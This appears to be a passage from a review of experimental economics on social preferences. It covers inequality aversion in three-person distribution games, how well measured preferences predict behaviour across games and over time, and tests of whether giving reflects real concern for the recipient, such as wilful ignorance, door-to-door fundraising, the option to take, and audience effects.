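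In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel used three-person games in which different motives favour different options. In one game, person 2 makes the choice and gets 4 German marks whichever option she picks.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Person 2, who chooses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
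| Person 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 21 | 19 |
| Person 2's Fehr-Schmidt utility | 4 − 5.5α | 4 − 4.5α | 4 − 3.5α |
| Share choosing it | 60% | 7% | 33% |

Anyone with a positive α chooses C. So does anyone with ERC preferences, because C brings her share of the total closest to a third. The lowest payoff is 4 in every option, so someone who cares about the total and the worst-off person chooses A, as 18 of the 30 participants did.

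Inequality aversion predicted choices no better when the chooser was the richest of the three people. It predicted that they would choose the option with the largest total, but only 27% did, while 53% chose the option that gave the poorest person the most. In another game, 77% gave up 2 of a possible 9 marks for an option that was better for both other people, although Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that everyone would take the 9 marks.

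Engelmann and Strobel then pooled their games. An extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 1.49, and an extra mark in the total payoff multiplied them by 1.23. Inequality aversion had no significant effect beyond these two. It looked important only when they left the lowest payoff out of the analysis, which suggests that it had predicted choices in some games because reducing inequality also helped the worst-off person.

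Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that this analysis describes an average person and so hides the third of participants who chose C. They also pointed out that the measures of inequality, total payoff and the chooser's own payoff are linearly dependent. The analyst therefore has to leave one out, and that choice affects which motives look significant. Their main objection was that all the participants studied economics or business, so they repeated the game above with other groups.

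| Group | Chose the largest total (A) | Chose the most equal option (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, economics and business students | 57.8% | 27.5% |
| Munich, other students | 25.3% | 54.2% |
| Zurich, economics and business students | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Zurich, other students and bank employees | 32.7% | 51.9% |

Across this game and a similar one, economics and business students were about 25 percentage points less likely than other people to choose the most equal option. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it.

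In their survey *Preferences over Income Distributions*, Engelmann and Strobel (2007) answered that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley participants were not economics students and still cared most about the total payoff and the worst-off. They also described an experiment by Linda Kamas and Anne Preston in which differences between fields of study seemed to arise mainly because most of the economics students were men. Gender cannot explain the results from Munich and Zurich, because the 25-point estimate already controls for it.

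The reply re-establishes inequality aversion as a common motive, but not the only one. Even among the non-economists, a quarter to a third chose the largest total. Some of those who chose C may also have been spiteful towards the richest person or wanted to help person 3, the second poorest.

### Predicting one game from another

Models can be compared in this way even if people behave inconsistently. Kamas and Preston tested consistency by giving each person ten three-person games. About two thirds made choices that fitted a single broad motive throughout: 13.5% were selfish, 27.1% were inequality averse, and 24.6% cared about the total payoff and the worst-off person. But for about three quarters of the inequality-averse people, α had to be above β to explain their choices in some games and below it in others, so no single pair of weights could describe them, even in games of the same kind.

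*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports a harder test, which used different kinds of game. At Royal Holloway, 72 non-economics students played four two-person games once each. They learned no results until the end, when a random draw determined which game would pay. The researchers estimated α and β from switching points in the ultimatum and dictator games, as described in the previous section. After dropping 11 people whose answers were inconsistent, they used these weights to predict the other decisions.

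In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid £14 each, mutual defection paid £10 each, and a lone defector got £17 while the cooperator got £7. Defecting on a cooperator gives a second mover a utility of 17 − 10β and cooperating gives her 14, so she should cooperate if her β is above 0.3. Of the 61 people, 41 had a β that high, and a first mover who knew this would cooperate if her α was below 0.52. In the public goods game, both players had £10 and every pound contributed returned 70p to each of them, so anyone with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing.

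| Decision | Who should make it | Number predicted | Number observed | Share of predicted people who did it | Share of the rest who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Return cooperation as second mover | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

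In the first three rows, the model predicted roughly the right number of people but largely the wrong ones. For example, it predicted that 20 people would contribute nothing, and 17 did, but only seven of those 17 were among the 20. The model's success for the group is also weaker evidence than it seems, because with so few participants, even a prediction of 30 first movers cooperating was not significantly different from the 21 who did.

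The last row shows the opposite pattern. Far fewer people returned cooperation than the model predicted, but those with a high β were more than twice as likely to do so. This is also the only row where the model makes a definite prediction for everyone, whatever they expect the other player to do.

### Why a model can fit groups but not individuals

Measurement error alone can produce this pattern. Suppose half of a population would cooperate, and that a preference test and a game each misclassify one person in four at random. Both would classify half the people as cooperators, so the test would predict the group's behaviour in the game perfectly. But the test and the game would classify only 62.5% of individuals the same way, compared with 50% for guesswork. The correlation between them would be 0.25, which would be statistically significant in only about half of studies with 61 people.

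Two people with a β of 0.6 can also make opposite choices in the public goods game if one expects her partner to contribute £10 and the other expects hers to contribute nothing. Blanco and colleagues did not ask people what they expected, so they could not tell whether people who chose differently had different preferences or only different expectations.

Neither explanation is enough, though. Someone with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing whatever she expects, yet 13 of these 20 people contributed. If random error were the main problem, a single yes-or-no decision should also have been a poor predictor. But the decision whether to return cooperation had a correlation of 0.49 with ultimatum offers, 0.41 with contributions and 0.43 with cooperating as first mover. The corresponding correlations for β were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.04.

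Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. A dictator's recipient can do nothing in return, so β measures a dislike of being ahead that doesn't involve reciprocity. A second mover responds to what the first mover has just done, and a proposer has to anticipate the responder's reaction.

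Some people behaved consistently in a way the model does not describe. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of their money, while eleven did none of these. Under the model, the nine cooperators should have had a low α, since cooperating first risks falling behind, but theirs was slightly higher than average. They may have followed a norm of cooperating and expecting others to do the same.

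### Later tests across games

Later studies disagree, but some of the disagreement fits the explanation based on beliefs. *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2019) reviews more than a dozen of them. Teyssier found that inequality aversion explained contributions to a public good when people moved in sequence, but not when they moved simultaneously and had to guess what others would contribute. Dannenberg and her co-authors found that groups of fair-minded people contributed more, but only if members had information about one another.

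Selfish reasons to cooperate can also hide the effect of other-regarding preferences. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand found that dictator gifts predicted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only when the game had no equilibrium with cooperation. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, selfish people had a reason to cooperate too. Beliefs about what others will do cannot explain every failure of measured preferences to predict behaviour. Yamagishi and colleagues found that rejecting ultimatum offers was unrelated to behaviour in other games, even though responders already know the offer when they decide and don't have to guess what the other player will do.

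Hedegaard and colleagues also ran their own test on a large, varied sample of Danes. They measured preferences with the equality equivalence test, which involves no strategic motives, and asked people how much they expected others to contribute to a public good. These measures let them predict each person's contribution and whether she would return trust in a trust game.

People who were willing to pay to help someone poorer contributed more and were more likely to return trust. This held after controlling for background, personality, cognitive ability and attitudes, and preferences were a more important predictor than any of the 21 other characteristics in the study. Gifts in a standard dictator game predicted behaviour poorly. The study is good evidence that preferences carry over between games, but even the best of the 22 predictors may leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

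### Whether people keep the same type

Two surveys can find the same share of altruists even if the altruists are different people, so the similar results from the German panel in 2016 and 2018 do not show that individuals kept the same preferences. To show that, researchers have to test the same people twice and check whether they get the same label more often than chance would predict. If labels were assigned at random in the proportions that clustering found for the three types in Denmark, 34% of people would get the same label twice.

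Repeated tests can disagree even when a person's preferences never change. Suppose a test assigns each person to the correct one of three types 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two tests of a person with stable preferences would then agree only 66% of the time. An agreement rate of two thirds could therefore reflect unstable preferences or an imperfect test.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tested students twice, about three months apart, and found three preference types that were stable over time. According to Hedegaard and colleagues, these types also predicted behaviour in a trust game and in a game with rewards and punishments. Hedegaard and colleagues' own experiments, in Denmark, spanned more than a year, so the links they found cannot come from a passing mood. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found that cooperative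 behaviour was correlated across five games played 124 days apart.

In the clustering study that found the same three types in four data sets, sorting people into those types predicted their other choices as accurately as a model that let every individual differ.

People with stable preferences may still choose differently depending on what they have just been doing. When Fehr, Naef and Schmidt had economics students play an ultimatum game before the three-person game in the table, the share choosing the largest total fell by 15 percentage points, and by 25 points in the similar game. They suggest that bargaining leads people to see one another as opponents. If so, preferences measured in a neutral setting should predict behaviour in a wage negotiation less well than in a vote.

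### Support for redistribution

Votes are a useful place to look for social preferences because one vote in a large election almost never changes the voter's own income. Thomas Epper, Ernst Fehr and their co-authors measured inequality aversion in about 9,000 Danes and compared it with their views on redistribution and official records of their gifts to charity. Disliking being ahead and disliking being behind should both increase support for policies that narrow income gaps. Only disliking being ahead should increase donations, because giving puts donors further behind richer people. The results supported these predictions, and the effects were large compared with those of other characteristics.

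In Switzerland, where citizens have voted on several strongly redistributive proposals, Epper, Fehr and Julien Senn found that inequality-averse and altruistic people supported redistribution more than selfish people did. The difference was largest among the affluent. The test is most informative for this group, since poorer people also have a selfish reason to support redistribution.

In a smaller Swiss sample, however, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt found no significant link between people's choices in the three-person games and where they placed themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Zurich participants at 7 on the scale were an estimated 4 percentage points less likely than those at 3 to choose the most equal option, but the 95% range runs from 15 points less likely to 8 points more likely, so a moderate link remains possible. The scale is also a weaker test than votes on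 specific proposals, because left and right stand for much besides redistribution.

The main weakness of all these studies is their evidence on causation. People with egalitarian politics may choose equal splits in an experiment because they recognise that the choice is about equality, in which case their political views explain the measured preference rather than the other way round.

### Pay and effort at work

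Fehr and Charness think laboratory and field evidence both suggest that unequal pay and wage cuts damage morale. In one field experiment, Alain Cohn, Fehr and two co-authors paired workers who did identical jobs for the same hourly wage. Workers whose pay was cut reduced their performance more than twice as much when their partner's pay stayed the same as when both took the cut. Workers did not change their performance when only their partner's pay was cut. We would expect this pattern if people mind earning less than others much more than they mind earning more.

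Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani varied pay within small production units in India for a month. Holding a worker's own wage fixed, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. Unequal pay had no detectable effect when workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. This fits the evidence that people accept inequality when it is earned.

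However, the fall in attendance does not follow from Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. A worker who stays at home loses a day's wage and takes nothing from her better-paid colleagues, so she ends up further behind them. Resentment towards the employer, or a wish to avoid the comparison, would explain the absences better.

The evidence on generous wages is less consistent, and Cooper and Kagel say gift exchange is hotly debated. When Uri Gneezy and John List unexpectedly raised pay from $12 to $20 an hour for students entering library data, output was 27% higher for the first 90 minutes, but then the effect disappeared. Sebastian Kube, Michel Maréchal and Clemens Puppe found that an unexpected wage cut reduced output by more than 20%, while an equal rise had no effect.

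These experiments show how workers respond on average, but not whether a measured preference predicts who responds. Cohn, Fehr and Lorenz Goette tested this by combining a one-time job with a laboratory game. A higher wage improved performance only among workers who felt underpaid at the original wage and had returned kindness in the game. This is the closest link between measured preferences and work, though it concerns reciprocity rather than α or β. The result may also explain why average responses to higher wages are often small, since many workers either feel fairly paid or do not reciprocate.

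Lim (2026), in *To Each Their Own*, found similar differences in how people react to comparisons with other workers. The experiment asked 793 online workers how much they would pay to learn, or to avoid learning, the average performance of earlier workers. About 23% valued the information more when they had done better themselves, and these competitive workers increased their effort by 8.7% when they received it before starting. The 32% who were indifferent to the information, and the 15% who would pay to avoid it beforehand, did not change their effort.

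Lim's measure predicts well partly because it is close to the behaviour it predicts. Participants answer questions about the same information they later receive, in the same session and for the same task. An α estimated from an ultimatum game would have to predict the same response from a choice about dividing money with a stranger.

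## Checking whether giving shows concern for the recipient

Researchers who estimate altruism treat a gift as evidence that the giver values what the recipient gets. But people may also give to look good, because they find it hard to refuse or think the experimenter expects it, or by mistake. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, argue that people mainly pursue their own interest as long as they can appear fair to others and even to themselves. Experimenters test such claims by keeping the cost of helping fixed and varying something that should not matter to a person who cares only about payoffs.

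### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between two options, A and B, whose payoffs came in two versions.

| | Conflict version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient |
| Option B | $5 each | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient |

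When dictators knew they were in the conflict version, 74% chose the equal split. Other dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a box to find out which one applied. Half of those in the conflict version did not click, and all of them chose A. Three quarters of those who clicked chose B, so only 37.5% chose the equal split.

Altruism alone cannot explain this drop. In the conflict version, B costs the dictator $1 and brings the recipient $4, so she chooses it if her altruism weight θ is above 1/4. Anyone with a θ that high should also click, because the information is free and might change her choice. If θ is 0.5, the information is worth 50 cents to her. Dana and his co-authors conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or others. Uncertainty about the consequences gives them "moral wiggle room"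 to behave selfishly.

Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, modelled a person who judges her own character by her actions. Suppose her θ is 0.2, and knowingly choosing A in the conflict version would hurt her self-image by the equivalent of 50 cents. If she knows she is in the conflict version, she chooses the equal split. It costs her $1, but she values the recipient's gain at 80 cents and avoiding the harm to her self-image at 50 cents. If she takes A without looking, she has an even chance of saving that $1 at the recipient's expense. Her average gain is 50 cents, less 40 cents for her concern about the recipient, so she avoids the information if ignorance hurts her self-image by less than 10 cents.

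Staying uninformed can harm a person's image less than a knowingly unfair choice does, because both weak altruists and selfish people choose it, which makes it weaker evidence of selfishness. Fehr (2025), in a *Corrigendum* to his review with Charness, calls the theory a convincing explanation of why weakly altruistic people may stay uninformed.

The basic result replicates, but the effect is usually smaller. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it in a comment on the original paper, using a double-blind experiment in which even the experimenter could not link choices to people. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled the decisions of 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Being able to avoid it lowered the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the original drop. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt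 drives prosociality across 20 countries*, found a similar pattern among 7,978 people.

It is less clear that dictators stay ignorant because of self-image. When Zachary Grossman required them to click a box to learn the payoffs, about 45% remained ignorant. That fell to 25% when they had to click either a box to learn the payoffs or another to avoid learning them, and to 3% when they had to click only to avoid learning them.

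Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a control condition in which the dictator's payoff went to a third person. Dictators in that condition had no money of their own at stake, so they could not be using ignorance as an excuse for selfishness. Across six studies, 62 to 73% of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41 to 56% avoided it when it was not. By this measure, image concerns account for only 14 to 34% of the avoidance. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion, or a dislike of trading one person's payoff against another's.

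Most of these studies were online and paid a tenth of the original amounts, so the information was worth only 5 cents to a dictator with a θ of 0.5. But people avoided it just as often when Exley and Kessler restored the original stakes. Even if the dictators were being lazy, that would only partly defend their altruism. Someone who will not click a box to find out whether she is costing a stranger $4 can hardly care much about the stranger, unless she has not thought about it.

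Wiggle room may matter less for the estimates in earlier sections, which come from many choices at different prices. Fehr and Charness cite an experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter and Andrea Robbett with 45 two-option dictator games, in which wiggle room did not significantly change the estimated preferences. When some gifts are very expensive, participants already have a good excuse to refuse.

### Avoiding the request

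Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators in a $10 game leave with $9, without the recipient ever learning about the game. About a third left. A person who cares only about payoffs should stay, because she could keep all $10, or keep $9 and give $1. Almost nobody paid to leave when recipients would not have known where any gift came from. Those who left seem to have wanted to avoid disappointing someone rather than to help.

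In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber also let people avoid a dictator game. Many people who shared when they had to play chose not to play when they had the option. Paying people more to play brought some of them back, but mainly those who shared the least. Experiments that assign everyone to a dictator game may therefore overestimate how much people share in situations they can avoid.

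DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people avoid requests for donations at home. They sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. The day before the visit, some households got a flyer with the hour of the visit. Others got a flyer with a box they could tick if they did not want a visit.

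People who enjoy giving should use the flyer to make sure they are at home. The simple flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9%, from 41% without a flyer, and the version with a box reduced it by 23%. The simple flyer did not reduce donations, possibly because it attracted some willing donors while others stayed away. The flyer with a box did reduce donations, nearly all of them gifts of $10 or less.

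The researchers assume that refusing in person makes people worse off, and that this loss shrinks steadily as the gift approaches an acceptable amount. To estimate the loss in dollars, they also offered households different payments for answering a survey and measured how much more often people were at home when the payment was higher.

| | Local hospital | Out-of-state charity |
|---|---|---|
| Households that gave when there was no flyer | 7% | 5% |
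| Fall in giving when the flyer had a box | 28% | 40% |
| Estimated cost of refusing in person | $3.75 | $1.44 |
| Average effect of a visit on a household's welfare | −$1.10 | −$0.44 |
| Net donations raised per household | $0.24 | $0 |

Suppose someone thinks $10 is an acceptable gift to the hospital, and each dollar she gives, up to that amount, is worth 70 cents to her. She would not give if nobody asked. When a fundraiser comes to her door, each dollar also spares her 37.5 cents' worth of pressure, so she gives $10. She ends up $3 worse off than if she had been out, but refusing would have left her $3.75 worse off. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser, and that three quarters of the people approached had no altruism towards these charities.

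Even if the flyers made the charities look less worthy, that would not explain why only small gifts fell. Donors who just wanted to avoid a conversation could have given by post or online, but only one household did. The evidence for social pressure is therefore strong, although Fehr and Charness point out that people may dislike pressure without worrying about their image. DellaVigna and colleagues also caution that people may have different motives for most of their giving, which does not depend on a stranger at the door.

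### Adding an option to take

Dictators in a standard game can show concern for the recipient only by giving, and their least generous option is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, 35% gave, and when they could take all $5, 10% did.

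If someone prefers giving $1 to giving nothing, the option to take money should not make her switch to giving nothing, since she could already have done that. Under the linear Fehr-Schmidt function, Charness and Rabin's function and CES, she should not start taking either. In each of these models, utility never rises as she moves further from her favourite division, so she cannot prefer taking to giving nothing.

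Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008). He favoured the explanation that participants try to work out what an experiment is about. If the only possible action is to give, they may conclude that they are supposed to give. Double-blind procedures do not solve this problem, because participants can act on what they think the experiment is for even if nobody will know what they did.

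List's participants might also have been unsure who was entitled to the money. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues removed that uncertainty in an experiment with the general public, and the option to take still reduced the share who gave. The researchers suggest that dictators want to show that they are not entirely selfish, or follow a norm that depends on the available options. Keeping the extra $5 is the most selfish choice in the standard game, but it looks restrained if the dictator could have taken another $5.

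Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-analysed the taking experiments in Engel's summary of dictator games and concluded that the option to take money does reduce giving. Even with this option, many of List's dictators left at least some of the recipient's money alone, and when both players had earned their money, most dictators neither gave nor took. The share of dictators who give something is therefore a poor measure of how many people are altruistic, but concern for the recipient also shows in what people choose not to take.

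### Giving in front of an audience

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled people who care what others think of them. In a simplified version that Fehr and Charness present, a person chooses how much to give, a, to maximise

U = va − C(a) + μE(v | a).

Here v is the value she places on each unit she gives, C(a) is the cost, and E(v | a) is what observers infer about v from her gift. The weight μ is larger when more people can see the gift or when she cares more about looking generous. The same formula can describe self-image if the observer is her later self, who remembers what she did but not why.

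In 2009, James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim proposed a signalling model to explain why so many dictators give exactly half. In the model, people differ in how much they value fairness and want others to think they value it highly. Each gives a little more than she would in private, to avoid looking less fair-minded. But an equal split is the fairest possible gift, so the most fair-minded people cannot distinguish themselves by giving more. People with a range of preferences therefore all give exactly half. Someone who gave $9 out of $20 would save only $1 and stand out from that group. The model can therefore explain exact equal splits. ERC cannot explain them, and the linear Fehr-Schmidt model needs a high β to do so.

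To test the model, they told participants in a $20 dictator game that everyone would learn the final payoffs, and that a random device might replace the dictator's decision with a fixed gift of either $0 or $1. A dictator could then choose the same amount, and observers might attribute it to the device.

| Chance that the device decides | Device's gift | Dictators choosing that gift | Dictators giving half |
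|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | – | 57% |
| 50% | $0 | 72% | 28% |
| 0% | $1 | – | 69% |
| 50% | $1 | About 45% | Just under 40% |

Many dictators gave exactly $1 when the device would also have given $1. A dictator who had simply become more selfish would have kept all the money, so the $1 gifts are good evidence that these dictators were hiding behind the device. The dictators who still gave half may have cared about the recipient, but they could also have been protecting their reputation.

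Mari Rege and Kjetil Telle found that contributions in a one-shot public goods game rose from 34% to 68% of the endowment when players had to count out their money in front of the group and write the amount on a blackboard. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier found that people worked much harder to earn donations for the Red Cross in public than in private. This effect was weaker when they also earned money for themselves, as the model predicts, because observers could attribute their effort to the money.

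By contrast, Molho and colleagues told some participants that all the others would see their choices online, and this had almost no effect on giving. In their summary, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, they suggest that an audience able to affect someone's reputation might matter more than anonymous strangers.

In most laboratory games, the other players cannot identify a giver but the experimenter can. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues prevented this in 1994 with a double-blind dictator game, in which about two thirds of dictators gave nothing. But later evidence suggests that the experimenter's knowledge does not matter much. Fehr and Charness cite two studies that found only small, insignificant effects from it in dictator, ultimatum and trust games. So concern about what the experimenter thinks is unlikely to explain most anonymous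 gifts.

### Mistakes that look generous

If the selfish choice is to give nothing, any mistake by a selfish person looks like generosity. Suppose everyone in a public goods game is selfish, but one player in five is confused and contributes a random amount. Contributions would average 10% of the endowment, even though no player cares about the others.

Andreoni tested whether contributions reflect kindness in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995) by paying some participants according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Contributing then helped a player's rivals and lowered her own rank, so any contributions probably came from confusion. He compared these contributions with those in ordinary games and concluded that about half of cooperation came from people who understood free riding and chose to be kind. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban instead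 replaced the other players with computers and attributed about half of the cooperation in ordinary games to confusion.

The shares of conditional cooperators reported earlier may have the same problem. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found in 2016 that people fell into the same types when they played with computers, whose welfare they had no reason to care about. Standard comprehension questions did not guarantee that participants understood the game. Some may have matched the computers' contributions out of a habit of matching other people, rather than from confusion in the ordinary sense, but those contributions still cannot show concern for a computer's payoff.

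Confusion is less likely to explain choices between two simple options. When Exley and Kessler told people the payoffs, 97% chose the option that was better for both recipients or for both the chooser and the recipient. The 74% of dictators who chose $5 each over $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient probably understood the choice.

People who understand a choice may still perceive the amounts imprecisely. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) had 300 students choose between money for themselves and a different amount for someone else. Half of them saw each amount as a sum to work out, such as €3.52 + €1.14. These students responded less to changes in the amounts and chose to give significantly more often.

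Witzig's model assumes that people combine what they see with what they expect. Suppose a woman values another person's euro at 60 cents. If she perceived the amounts accurately, she would take €7 for herself rather than give the other person €10, because the ratio of the two amounts, 0.7, is above 0.6. But if she expects a ratio of 0.5 and gives the expected and actual ratios equal weight on a logarithmic scale, she perceives a ratio of √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59. She therefore gives the €10, although her concern for the other person has not changed. If she expected a higher ratio, the same imprecision could make her act more selfishly.

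To separate perception from preferences, Witzig asked the students whether the first number in each pair was larger than half of the second. Those who saw sums also chose the first number less often in this task, even though no money for another person was involved. This suggests that the extra giving came largely from misperceiving the numbers, and that estimates of altruism may be biased if they ignore such errors. Witzig also cites a study by Bao and Pei in which people who were less certain about their decisions contributed more to a public good.

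### Raising the stakes

In a meta-analysis, Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay found that dictators give a somewhat smaller share when stakes are higher, while ultimatum offers hardly change. If people gave only because it was a cheap way to look good or please the experimenter, their generosity should largely disappear at high stakes.

The study with the largest stakes took place outside the laboratory. Ryan Dwyer and colleagues studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. People who had to share their spending decisions on Twitter were about as generous as those who had to keep them private, so a wish to impress the public doesn't easily explain the giving. But much of the money may have gone to family and friends,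 which makes the study weaker evidence of concern for strangers.

Higher stakes have a clearer effect on rejections. In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron raised the sum in an ultimatum game from a day's wages to a month's. Offers did not change significantly, but responders rejected similar offers about 17% less often at the highest stakes. Cooper and Kagel report that the rejection rate for the lowest quarter of offers in Slonim and Roth's experiment fell from 40% to 17% as the stakes rose.

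The linear Fehr-Schmidt model cannot explain this drop, because in that model the smallest share a responder accepts does not depend on the size of the sum. A penalty that grows more slowly than the payoff gap would make rejections rarer at high stakes, and the Dutch estimates described earlier show such a penalty for being behind.

People also behave differently when no real money is at stake. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) found that in an online dictator game with 1,195 people, hypothetical choices clustered around the equal split, while choices for real money varied more. The pattern was the same at the higher stakes of £5. Studies that use hypothetical questions may therefore miss differences between people that matter for estimating types.

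### What belongs in the utility function

Economists need to add a term to the utility function when people who understand the payoffs change their choices because of something else they care about. Audience effects meet this test, so a model of visible giving needs a term for social image. A model of fundraising needs a term for the disutility from refusing, or economists using it will wrongly conclude that every gift makes the donor better off. The taking experiments also justify a term that depends on the available options, such as one for a social norm, unless participants were only doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

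The case for a self-image term is weaker. It may help explain why some people avoid information, but changing which box they have to click has a larger effect than image concerns seem to have. Experimenters can prevent much of this avoidance by making people actively choose whether to learn the consequences.

Confusion and misperception are reasons to improve experiments and statistical models rather than to add new preferences. Researchers can measure confusion with computer partners, show amounts as single numbers, and let people take as well as give. They can also allow for random error when they estimate preferences. *Theory as data compression* (2026) did this with data from a sequential prisoner's dilemma and found that error terms improved the fit of social preference models enough to justify the added complexity. To account for the effect of stakes, researchers must change the shape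 of the existing penalties, but they don't need to add another motive.

None of the new terms can replace the dislike of being behind or the wish to punish. Fehr and Charness observe that image concerns do not easily explain why people reject low offers, because destroying someone else's money does not make a person look generous.
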